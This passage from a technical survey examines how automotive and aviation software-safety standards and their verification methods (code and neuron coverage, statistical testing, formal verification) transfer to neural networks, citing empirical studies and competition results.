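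About 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply. Most of those that applied directly, such as boundary values and error guessing, do not depend on a component's inner workings. Fault injection also applied, since testers can break a network's connections or alter its weights. Walk-throughs, in which reviewers step through a design or its code, needed adapting because people cannot follow how a network produces its output. The highly recommended techniques that still applied directly were mostly those for lower ASILs, so the standard is weakened most for the highest-risk components.

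Salay and Czarnecki's longer 2018 audit counts 83 methods, again with 34 at unit level. It gives no overall total, but its verdicts on those 34 are as follows.

| Unit-level methods | Number | Verdict for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of describing a design | 4 | Apply |
| Design and coding principles | 10 | Do not apply |
| Checks of the design and code, such as inspection and static analysis | 8 | Generally apply, but rely heavily on progress in making models understandable |
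| Types of test | 5 | Four apply, some only in part or with changes; comparing a model with its code does not |
| Ways of deriving test cases | 4 | Apply if there is a partial specification |
| Structural coverage measures | 3 | Do not apply directly; similar measures might |

The ten principles, the comparison test and the three coverage measures are 14 of the 34 methods (41%), which agrees with the earlier audit.

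Salay and Czarnecki also calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing remains usable when a component has no specification or people cannot understand it. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASILs. If people can understand the component but have no specification for it, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remain usable. If they have a specification but cannot understand the component, the figures are 26% and 97%. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so at most 26% of verification and 52% of testing can be used on it without adaptation. Partial specifications, such as invariants, can recover some of the loss.

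Both audits assess whether developers can apply a method to a learned model, but not whether the result still means the same thing. The 2018 audit counts equivalence classes as applicable, although the assumption that made a few tests sufficient no longer holds. The share of methods that are useful is therefore likely to be smaller than the share counted as applicable.

The 2018 audit also proposes rules that would add requirements to a justification like the one in Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800. Developers would first have to assess whether ordinary programming could meet the safety requirement, and use it if so. They would also have to choose the most understandable type of model that can do the job, or defend a less understandable one in the safety case. An assessor could check both points before training began.

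Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) were more critical in *Safely Entering the Deep*. Their literature review and workshops with experts from the Swedish car industry confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They ruled out source code reviews and "exhaustive coverage testing". The second objection is partly misdirected, because ISO 26262 does not demand exhaustive coverage. They recommended testing whole systems in simulation and surrounding networks with safety cages. SMIRK, which has the same lead author, later did both.

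ISO/PAS 8800 now has an annex that analyzes the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Another annex covers how to identify the software units in systems based on neural networks, since unit-level methods can't be applied without them. ISO labels both annexes informative, so neither adds requirements.

### The code that runs the model

Defenders of the traditional methods can reply that these methods still cover the ordinary code around a model. The network also runs as a program, which can contain ordinary mistakes. The later analysis by Bezzecchi and colleagues supports this reply. Under the draft aviation standard, DO-178C stays unchanged for the software that implements a model.

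The methods work here because the trained model serves as a complete specification, giving an exact expected result for every input. Suppose a programmer implementing the small network forgets to set negative sums to zero in the second layer. For the input (0, 1), b₂ then contributes −2 instead of 0, and the score is −7 instead of −5. This one test exposes the mistake, whether or not the picture really shows a pedestrian.

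Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers must integrate the installed model into the wider software or system before they can compare it with the trained one. Small differences between the two can change the answer. For example, the small network's score at (0.1, 0.53) is −0.01, but it would become 0.2 if the car's computer rounded its inputs to one decimal place.

The natural way to look for such differences is to run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. ISO 26262 lists this method as a back-to-back comparison between a model and its code. Salay and Czarnecki ruled it out for machine learning, but it suits this purpose well.

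None of this helps if the model has learned the wrong thing. For example, a perfect implementation of the steering network would still turn right when given the darker photograph.

### Which methods transfer

| Method | For ordinary code, including the code that runs the model | For what the model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tests based on requirements | Yes | Yes, as far as people can specify the behaviour |
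| Equivalence classes and boundary values | Yes | For finding gaps and reporting results by class, but a few tests cannot stand for a whole class |
| Fault injection | Yes | For showing how the system copes with a damaged model |
| Back-to-back comparison | Yes, between the trained and installed versions | No, since both versions share the same errors |
| Inspection and walk-throughs | Yes | Only for models that people can read, such as small decision trees |
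| Structural coverage | Yes | Only for models with readable branches; networks have no established substitute |

A standard could therefore require a good deal for learned models, including results for each equivalence class and tests of invariants. But it could not give engineers a criterion for when they have tested enough, as coverage does for conventional software. Developers of a neural network have to decide that on other grounds and justify the decision.

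## Experiments on whether coverage measures find faults

Developers of conventional software use coverage to decide when to stop testing, but it contributes to safety only if tests with high coverage find more faults. To study this, researchers need programs with known faults, and they usually make these programs by mutation. A tool copies the program many times and makes one small change to each copy, such as replacing "and" with "or" in the braking function. A set of tests "kills" one of these mutants if at least one test fails on it. Researchers use the share of mutants killed to measure how well the tests find faults.

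### Higher coverage or simply more tests

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) reports the largest experiment of this kind up to that time. Inozemtseva and Holmes used five open-source Java programs of between 80,000 and 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets from the tests that the programs' developers had written, with 1,000 sets at each of several sizes from three tests to 3,000. They measured each set's statement coverage, branch coverage and a measure closely related to MC/DC.

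Inozemtseva and Holmes report their results using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of test sets in which the set with higher coverage also kills more mutants, minus the share in which it kills fewer. A τ of 1 means the rankings by coverage and by mutants killed agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. When they ignored the number of tests in each set, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95.

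However, a larger set of tests tends to cover more code and kill more mutants. Comparing only sets of the same size lowered the correlation in every program. In Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on set size. In Joda Time, which handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. The stricter coverage measures did no better than statement coverage.

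A second score, which counts only mutants in code that the tests ran, correlated even more weakly with coverage. It measures how thoroughly the tests examine that code, but it leaves out the most obvious benefit of coverage, since a test cannot find a fault in code it never runs. The share of all mutants killed is more relevant to a safety assessor, and its correlation with coverage was generally moderate even among test sets of equal size.

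Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that aviation's MC/DC requirement "may increase expenses without necessarily increasing quality". Their data cannot show whether this is true, because even the developers' complete test sets covered only 9% to 70% of the code on the measure closest to MC/DC, whereas aviation software at DAL A is expected to reach full coverage. Some earlier studies found that coverage made a difference only when it was high, and Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect. Eight of the twelve earlier studies they review found that at least one type of coverage was related to fault detection independently of the number of tests.

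Gopinath and colleagues (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion at the same conference in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*. They compared 250 Java projects, each with its own tests, instead of many sets of tests for one program. Statement coverage was the best predictor of the share of mutants killed, and the number of tests added nothing to the prediction. This design is closer to an assessor's situation, because an assessor normally has to decide whether one set of tests for a product is good enough.

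Holmes and Gopinath later worked together to resolve the disagreement. Their joint paper, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), argues that researchers should not hold the number of tests constant. Developers write tests to check features or reproduce bugs, not to reach a particular number. The number of tests, their coverage and the faults they find also rise together, so holding one constant inevitably weakens the link between the other two.

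They also found a statistical trap in a later study that used fixed sizes with real faults. When the outcome is only "found" or "not found", its correlation with a normally distributed test score cannot exceed

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where p is the probability of finding the fault, and z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area above it. The maximum is about 0.80 when p is 0.5, and 0.58 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Even a perfect relationship can therefore look moderate. This limit does not explain the low figures from 2014, because Inozemtseva and Holmes used the share of many mutants killed and not a yes-or-no outcome.

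In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults in Java programs. They added tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage, and compared the result with a random selection of the same size. The tests chosen for coverage were more likely to expose the fault. Once they reached full coverage, adding tests chosen to kill mutants increased detection further. But coverage was a poor guide to which tests to delete. When they reduced a complete set of tests to a smaller one with the same coverage, it lost much of its ability to find faults.

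### MC/DC on a satellite

Critics in the aviation industry have complained that MC/DC is expensive and finds few errors, but firms seldom publish their test results. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) is a rare public study, covering about 6,000 lines of software that controlled the orientation of a scientific satellite. The testers first derived tests from the specification, then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests for the parts of the code that the first tests had missed. This second stage took about 40% of the total testing time.

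Most of the extra tests showed that the code was correct, but some revealed errors that the first stage had missed. One error involved the satellite's four solar paddles. An older version of the software had set a variable to 1 when the paddles were open. The new version used a separate bit for each paddle, so the value was 15 with all four open. Part of the program still checked for a 1, so it kept calculating the satellite's motion as if the paddles were folded. The effect was too small for testers to notice in simulation, but the coverage report showed that one branch had never run. Another test selected an invalid magnetometer value and crashed the program, because the code for handling this error was faulty.

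Branch coverage would also have exposed the paddle error. Dupuy and Leveson describe another error that only MC/DC revealed, but say it would have caused no damage. They still favour MC/DC, partly because it was not much harder to achieve than branch coverage in this software. MC/DC may be much harder to achieve in other software, since only 11% of this program's decisions had more than one condition. The study also does not show what the testers would have found if they had spent the same 40% of their time on more tests from the specification.

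### Coverage as a target and as a check

Developers can use coverage as a check on what tests written for other reasons have missed, or as a target when deciding which tests to write. A report may show 100% coverage either way, but the tests behind it can differ greatly in quality.

Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, compared the two uses on seven safety-critical systems. Four came from cockpit software by Rockwell Collins, one from a NASA design for docking the space shuttle and two from a medical infusion pump. To use coverage as a target, they had a tool search for tests that would achieve MC/DC. To use it as a check, they generated random tests and kept those that increased coverage. They compared each resulting set with purely random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median share of mutants that the tests detected from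 the system's outputs.

| System | MC/DC as target | Random, same length | MC/DC as check | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral flight guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
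| Infusion pump, dosing | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% |

In all four cockpit systems, tests generated to achieve MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests. The tool tended to produce MC/DC tests that lasted one or two steps and left most inputs at their default values, while the random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input. A test that short can make a condition change a decision, as MC/DC requires, but end before the wrong result reaches an output where a tester would see it.

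Random testing did badly on the other three systems because much of their behaviour begins only after a particular sequence of events. It reached between 49% and 64% MC/DC, while the tool reached more than 91%. The tool's tests therefore found many more mutants than the random tests did, but they still missed about 60% or more.

Using MC/DC as a check brought small gains of up to about five percentage points in the cockpit systems, but made almost no difference in the other three, where the random tests never came close to full coverage. Gay and colleagues conclude that coverage is best used after engineers have written their tests, to find what the tests missed. This is already recommended practice in aviation, but Gay and colleagues warn that it depends on the testers' honesty, since a tool can now generate tests to fill any gaps in the coverage report.

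Firms face the same temptation under ISO 26262, which requires them to add tests or give a rationale when coverage is insufficient. Suppose a firm has reached 92% branch coverage and uses a tool to generate tests for the rest. Coverage rises to 100%, but the new tests may check very little. An engineer could learn more about the software by examining the untested branches and explaining each one, though coverage would stay at 92%.

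Part of the problem is the definition of MC/DC, which a standard could change. Gay and colleagues also tried observable MC/DC, which requires the effect of each condition to reach an output. Tests written for this target detected more mutants than random tests in all seven systems. In the first part of the cockpit display, they detected 90.5% of mutants, compared with 18.6% for ordinary MC/DC. Observable MC/DC takes more effort to achieve, and its tests still missed most mutants in the docking system.

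### Neuron coverage put to the test

When Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017, they gave two main reasons to prefer it to code coverage. It was harder to satisfy, and images of different handwritten digits tended to activate different neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 of about 84 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. Unlike code coverage, neuron coverage therefore varies with the kinds of image in a test set. Neither result shows that tests with higher neuron coverage find more errors.

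In another experiment, which bears more directly on that question, they searched for images on which networks disagree, both with and without neuron coverage as an additional goal. Each search started from 2,000 images of digits. In three comparisons, adding the goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and made the altered images 7% to 30% more varied, but reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%.

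Pei and colleagues reasonably consider the variety more important, because many disagreements can have the same underlying cause. But they measured variety by how much the pixels had changed, and two very different images can expose the same weakness. The experiment therefore doesn't show that neuron coverage revealed more kinds of error.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified existing methods of generating adversarial inputs so that the search also increased neuron coverage, and measured fault detection by how often the resulting inputs fooled the network. Higher coverage went with fewer errors found, inputs that were less natural, and predictions concentrated on particular classes. Coverage was therefore a counterproductive target in these experiments.

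In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan and colleagues (2020) tested whether coverage is related to a network's quality, which they measured by its accuracy under adversarial attack. Searches guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than searches that follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the input most increases the network's error. Networks retrained on inputs from the coverage-guided searches were also less robust than those retrained on inputs from the gradient searches. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison with a larger model and higher-resolution images, and confirmed that the coverage-guided searches were less effective.

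The small network in the previous section shows one way such searches can miss an error. Two of its inputs activated the same neurons, but the network detected the pedestrian in only one of them. If a search guided by neuron coverage tried that input first, the other would add no coverage, so the search could discard it even though it exposes the failure.

Neuron coverage can also be too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and reports finding unusual behaviour that tests with 100% coverage had missed. By contrast, all 10,000 images in a standard test set of digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three of Pei and colleagues' networks. Coverage depends heavily on the network and on how strongly a neuron must respond to count as activated, so two suppliers that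 both reported 80% neuron coverage might have done very different amounts of testing.

### Newer measures and coverage of the inputs

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to repair these measures by proposing neural coverage, which has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) explain that developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing, because adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from one neuron. The score is based on the variance, which is 100. If the tester adds two tests that produce 5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5.

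Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the result is 62.5, but if they come last, the result is 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a standard could not require a percentage of it.

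Kim and colleagues also question the evidence researchers use to judge coverage measures. Many studies count a measure as successful when it scores adversarial inputs higher than ordinary ones. Yuan and colleagues tested this criterion with 1,000 images containing adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. The older measures failed to rank 10,000 ordinary images above these 1,000, which Yuan and colleagues took to mean that the measures were responding to the alterations and not to errors.

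Kim and colleagues disagree with that test too. Images close to the point where a network changes its answer can be valuable even if they cause no error today. A test set of only failures may leave most normal conditions untested, so there is no reason to expect it to have high coverage. They think the field has been confusing how much of the possible behaviour a test set exercises with how many failures it contains.

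Measures based on inputs instead of neurons have done better. Kim and colleagues report that input domain coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. This method uses a neural network to compress each image into a small number of features, then counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. It resembles EASA's advice to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into boxes and look for empty ones, except that a network finds the features instead of experts listing them. The two methods have a similar weakness. A network trained on summer images may have no feature that represents snow, so the absence of snow would not appear as a gap.

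The 2020 criticisms of neuron coverage as a target therefore still apply. The evidence comes mostly from small networks. Pei and colleagues' 15 models had about 132,000 neurons in total, and results from them may not hold for much larger models. But anyone who wants to prescribe neuron coverage for large models would still need evidence that it works there.

### What seeded faults and adversarial inputs leave out

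For one of the infusion pump systems, the results depended heavily on which faults were used. Tests written to achieve MC/DC did almost three times as well as random tests at detecting mutants. But an early version of the dosing software had seven real faults, including letting the pump start with an empty drug reservoir and letting a patient request another dose immediately after an interruption. On that version, only 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests.

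The advantage did reverse, although the two comparisons are not quite alike, because the second counts failing tests and many of those failures could come from the same fault. Gay and colleagues suggest that the advantage reversed because the mutants were small mistakes in existing code, while many of the real faults were features that developers had forgotten or left unclear in the specification. Coverage measures cannot draw attention to missing code.

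Mutation experiments also give every mutant equal weight. A test set that kills 95% of mutants but misses the one that disables the brakes would score higher than one that kills 80% and finds every dangerous fault. Dupuy and Leveson note that MC/DC has no direct connection to a system's safety requirements. To know whether coverage reduces danger, researchers would have to weight faults by the harm they could cause.

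For learned models, the experiments differ more from conditions on the road. Most studies count adversarial inputs as faults, although a car will rarely meet one by chance. The road worker that SMIRK often missed appeared in ordinary simulated images. A study that counted only adversarial inputs would have ignored this failure, so its results could not show whether a coverage measure helps testers find such failures.

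### Coverage as a minimum

Coverage can be useful even if it correlates only weakly with finding faults. The correlation shows how well coverage ranks sets of tests, whereas a minimum check only has to catch sets with serious gaps. The testers of the HETE-2 satellite could see from their coverage report which code had never run, most of which handled errors. They could read that code, work out what it was for and write a test. This would have been worth doing even if coverage could not show which of two sets that had both reached 90% was better. Inozemtseva and Holmes likewise consider coverage useful for finding poorly tested parts of a program, and object only to using it as a quality target.

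Neuron coverage is much harder to defend in this way. If a report shows that a neuron was never active, engineers usually cannot tell what it is for, which image would activate it or whether it affects safety. If 25 random images can activate nearly all the neurons in some networks, almost any set of tests would pass the check.

These results weaken the case for requiring a verification method for AI just because conventional software has one. *Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC, November 2020), a technical report on testing AI, introduces testers to neuron coverage and five related measures but imposes no requirements. If a binding standard had required full neuron coverage that year, a firm might have complied with a few dozen images, and its customers could have mistaken the perfect score for evidence of safety.

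Leaving out the measure also carries a risk, because a firm with poor tests and a persuasive argument may then pass the assessment. An assessor of conventional software who sees 40% branch coverage can demand more tests or an explanation, whatever the firm says about the quality of its engineering. An assessor of a neural network has no equivalent figure and must find separate grounds for challenging each firm's testing.

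The evidence better supports a minimum based on inputs. A standard could require enough test images for each important combination of conditions in the ODD, and a separate failure rate for each kind of pedestrian. An assessor could check both without understanding the network's neurons, and the separate failure rates would have exposed SMIRK's problem with the road worker.

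## What statistical tests and mathematical proofs can guarantee

Statistical testing and mathematical proof are the two main candidates for concrete verification methods for learned models. With statistics, a developer can calculate how many test images are needed to rule out a given failure rate, without knowing anything about the network's neurons. A mathematical proof uses the network's weights and can cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried.

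### Tests without a failure

Suppose a detector fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. Its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below 5%, a developer needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The detector must pass 2,995 tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below one in a thousand. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 tests.

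Hawkins's stop-sign detector is allowed to miss up to 5% of frames, and a test of 59 frames without a miss would support the claim that it meets this requirement. But such a short test rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses 4% of frames meets the requirement but has only a 9% chance of passing. A longer test that allows some misses would reject fewer good detectors.

Developers whose detector fails the test may be tempted to try again with new images. A detector that fails on exactly one image in a thousand has a 5% chance of passing each test of 2,995 images, so over 14 attempts it will probably pass at least once. A standard that required such a test would have to make developers set the number of tests in advance and report every attempt.

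Hawkins's conditions for a stop sign give up to 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage. By the same arithmetic, showing a miss rate below 5% in each combination would take at least 59 × 1,728 = 101,952 images of stop signs, about twice as many as the example has for all 43 types of sign.

### Failure rates too low to test

For a system that runs continuously, the rule gives a test time of 3/λ hours, where λ is the failure rate per hour. To support the limit of one failure per 10,000 hours proposed for automated driving, testers would need 30,000 failure-free hours, or 300 hours in each of 100 cars. For the airliner limit of one failure per billion hours, they would need three billion failure-free hours, or 1,000 years of flying by the fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier.

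In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA give the example of a flight computer that processes ten inputs a second and is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On average, one such computer would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one.

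Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs rarely. If a program handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. A flight computer or a car's camera handles many inputs a second, so testers have little idle time to skip.

Engineers can also fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

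Redundancy, such as a second sensor in a car, looks more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether the components fail independently. If three programs vote and each fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the programs may not fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would occur if the versions failed independently.

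Testing cannot show whether failures in very reliable systems are independent. Butler and Finelli consider versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. Two networks trained on the same images could easily fail together, and so could two cameras in the same fog.

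Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a different argument. Suppose engineers start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and their only evidence is that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. Raising that chance to 99% would take 99,000 failure-free hours. Engineers could start from more optimistic assumptions, but much of their confidence would then come from those assumptions rather than the tests. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

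According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The limits apply to conventional software too. Nobody has shown by measurement that a DAL A program fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers infer this from traceable requirements, readable code and measured coverage, and Butler and Finelli note that no experiment could confirm that any such method delivers the required rate. It would be unfair to demand this measurement only of AI. But neural network developers have less of the other evidence, so their case depends more on test results.

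### Error rates from a held-out test set

Most learned models fail some tests, so developers need a range for the true error rate. Suppose they test a finished model on n images that played no part in its development. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error rate then differs from the measured one by no more than

ε = √( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n )

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of independent results differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69 and ε = √(3.69 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Halving this margin requires four times as many images.

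If a detector misses 3% of the 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true miss rate between 1.6% and 4.4%, so it meets a limit of 5%. If it misses 4%, the range extends to 5.4%, and the inequality can't show that it meets the limit. An exact calculation for the second detector gives a range of about 3.6% to 4.4%, which is below the limit. Hoeffding's range is wider because the inequality has to hold for any error rate. Two firms with identical results could therefore reach opposite verdicts unless the standard specified which calculation to use.

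The bound also assumes that developers chose the model before they saw the test results. If they test 100 candidates on the same images and keep the best, the margin has to hold for all 100 at once. The 2 in the formula becomes 200, and the margin grows to 2.0 points.

Bounds based on the training data have the same problem on a much larger scale. Training uses the data to choose a model, so the simplest bound has to hold for every model the network could become. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, could become any of 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ models. With 10,000 training images, the margin is about 3,300 percentage points, although no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing it to one point would take about 110 billion images. Theorists have therefore looked for bounds that depend less on models that training is unlikely to produce, for example by using the size of the weights.

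EASA's Objective LM-04 requires generalisation bounds. EASA managed the MLEAP project, a two-year study by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, to find concrete ways of meeting such objectives. The *MLEAP Final report* (2024) lists misunderstanding of the bounds among the main pitfalls, because some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who trusted such a measure when comparing two networks could choose the one that generalises worse.

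The MLEAP researchers also looked for ways to show that data are complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence this, and tried methods on tables, images and speech. No method isolated even a few of the factors, and all the methods needed rigorous expert analysis. The researchers still found the methods useful for organising an assessment, but they did not find a single test that an assessor could rely on alone.

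### What the numbers assume

All these figures assume that testers draw inputs independently from the conditions of use. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 100 encounters with pedestrians may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. With 100 tests, the margin is 14 percentage points.

The measured miss rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If 5% of the test images show night scenes, it will miss 1.45% of pedestrians in the test. If 30% of the pedestrians a car meets appear at night, it will miss 3.7% of them on the road. This difference exceeds the 1.4-point margin, and adding more images in the same proportions would not reveal it.

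The calculations also assume the labels are correct. If people mislabel 1% of images, a set of 2,995 will contain about 30 wrong labels, which is far too many to support a claim of one failure in a thousand. Some wrong labels make a good detector look bad, while others hide failures, as when both the network and the labeller miss a pedestrian in dark clothes.

Finally, the model in the car has to be the one that was tested. Butler and Finelli treat each corrected program as a new program, and retraining can change every weight in a network. The ISO/IEC draft TS 42119-3 likewise warns that software updates and new data can affect the conditions of an analysis. A car maker that updated its driving software every few months would have to repeat the 30,000 hours each time, or argue that some of the earlier hours still counted.

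### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification does not rely on a sample of test cases. Zhang and Li (2019) note in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that it can work on a network with fixed weights, but a network that keeps learning needs checks while it runs.

The small network used earlier to explain coverage can show the method. It reports a pedestrian when its score, s = b₁ + b₂ − b₃, is positive. Suppose developers want to prove that it does so whenever x = 0.1 and y lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A tool can calculate with the whole range at once:

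1. **State the property.** The tool looks for any input in the range with a score of zero or less.
2. **Bound the first layer.** Over this range, a₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, a₂ is 0, and a₃ lies between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. **Carry the bounds forward.** These limits put b₁ between 1.3 and 1.9, b₂ between 0.3 and 1.9, and b₃ between 0.1 and 2.1.
4. **Check the score.** The lowest score these bounds allow is 1.3 + 0.3 − 2.1 = −0.5, so the tool has not yet proved the property.
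5. **Split the range and repeat.** For y from 0.2 to 0.3, the lowest possible score is 0.9. For y from 0.3 to 0.4, it is 0.2. Both are positive, so the network reports a pedestrian throughout the range.

The first attempt failed because it combined a low b₁, which occurs only when y is near 0.2, with a high b₃, which occurs only when y is near 0.4, and no single input produces both. Splitting the range reduces this kind of error. The leading tools also express each neuron's limits as linear functions of the inputs, which keeps track of how neurons vary together. When a neuron could be on or off, they can treat the two cases separately.

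If the range extended to y = 0.6, the tool could return that value as a counterexample, since the score there is −0.5. In hard cases the number of splits can grow exponentially, so the tool runs out of time without an answer.

### How large a network tools can verify

An annual competition measures progress on larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 sets and 13 competing tools by July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the sets.

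| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
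| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of the largest network, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are much smaller but contain more complicated functions than on/off neurons. Verification tools have also improved quickly. When researchers first posed the collision-avoidance problems, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

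The traffic-sign results show that a good test score implies little about robustness. Two of the three networks identify more than 95% of German test images correctly. Yet for 36 of the 45 problems, the winner found a way to change the network's answer by altering each pixel by at most 15 brightness levels, and sometimes by far fewer. Results were better for a simplified detector from the YOLO family, which SMIRK and the stop-sign example also use. The winner proved 66 of 72 properties for this detector, but on images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

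Verification tools are programs and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on problems designed to hide counterexamples from the usual searches. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The people who set those problems had removed images with known counterexamples, so the results do not show whether ACT was better or mistaken.

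Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that others can check, which would let an assessor accept a result without trusting the tool.

### Why a robustness proof does not define a pedestrian

A robustness proof usually starts from one photograph that a person has labelled. It shows that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of that photograph, such as one brightness level per pixel. The proof assumes that the label is correct. If someone had labelled a litter bin as a pedestrian, a tool could prove just as rigorously that the network labels the bin a pedestrian in all of those images. The proof also does not cover the next photograph, which may differ from the first by far more than one brightness level in thousands of pixels.

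To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, developers would need to define mathematically which images show a pedestrian. That definition would be even harder to write than the ones Salay and Czarnecki tried to write in words.

The regions in these proofs are also small compared with how far a car's camera moves on the road. One set of problems in the competition concerns tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved that the network's answer did not change in 93 of 100 cases. At 50 km/h, a car with a camera recording 30 frames a second moves almost half a metre between frames.

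Some researchers describe larger changes with a second network, which generates images from a few numbers. In one set of 21 properties, this network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance in varying surroundings, and the tool checks whether the tested network's estimate stays close to that distance. The winning tool proved 8 of the properties and found counterexamples to 12. These proofs cover changes that matter to a driver, but only in images the generator can draw. Whether those images resemble real roads closely enough is a question for validation.

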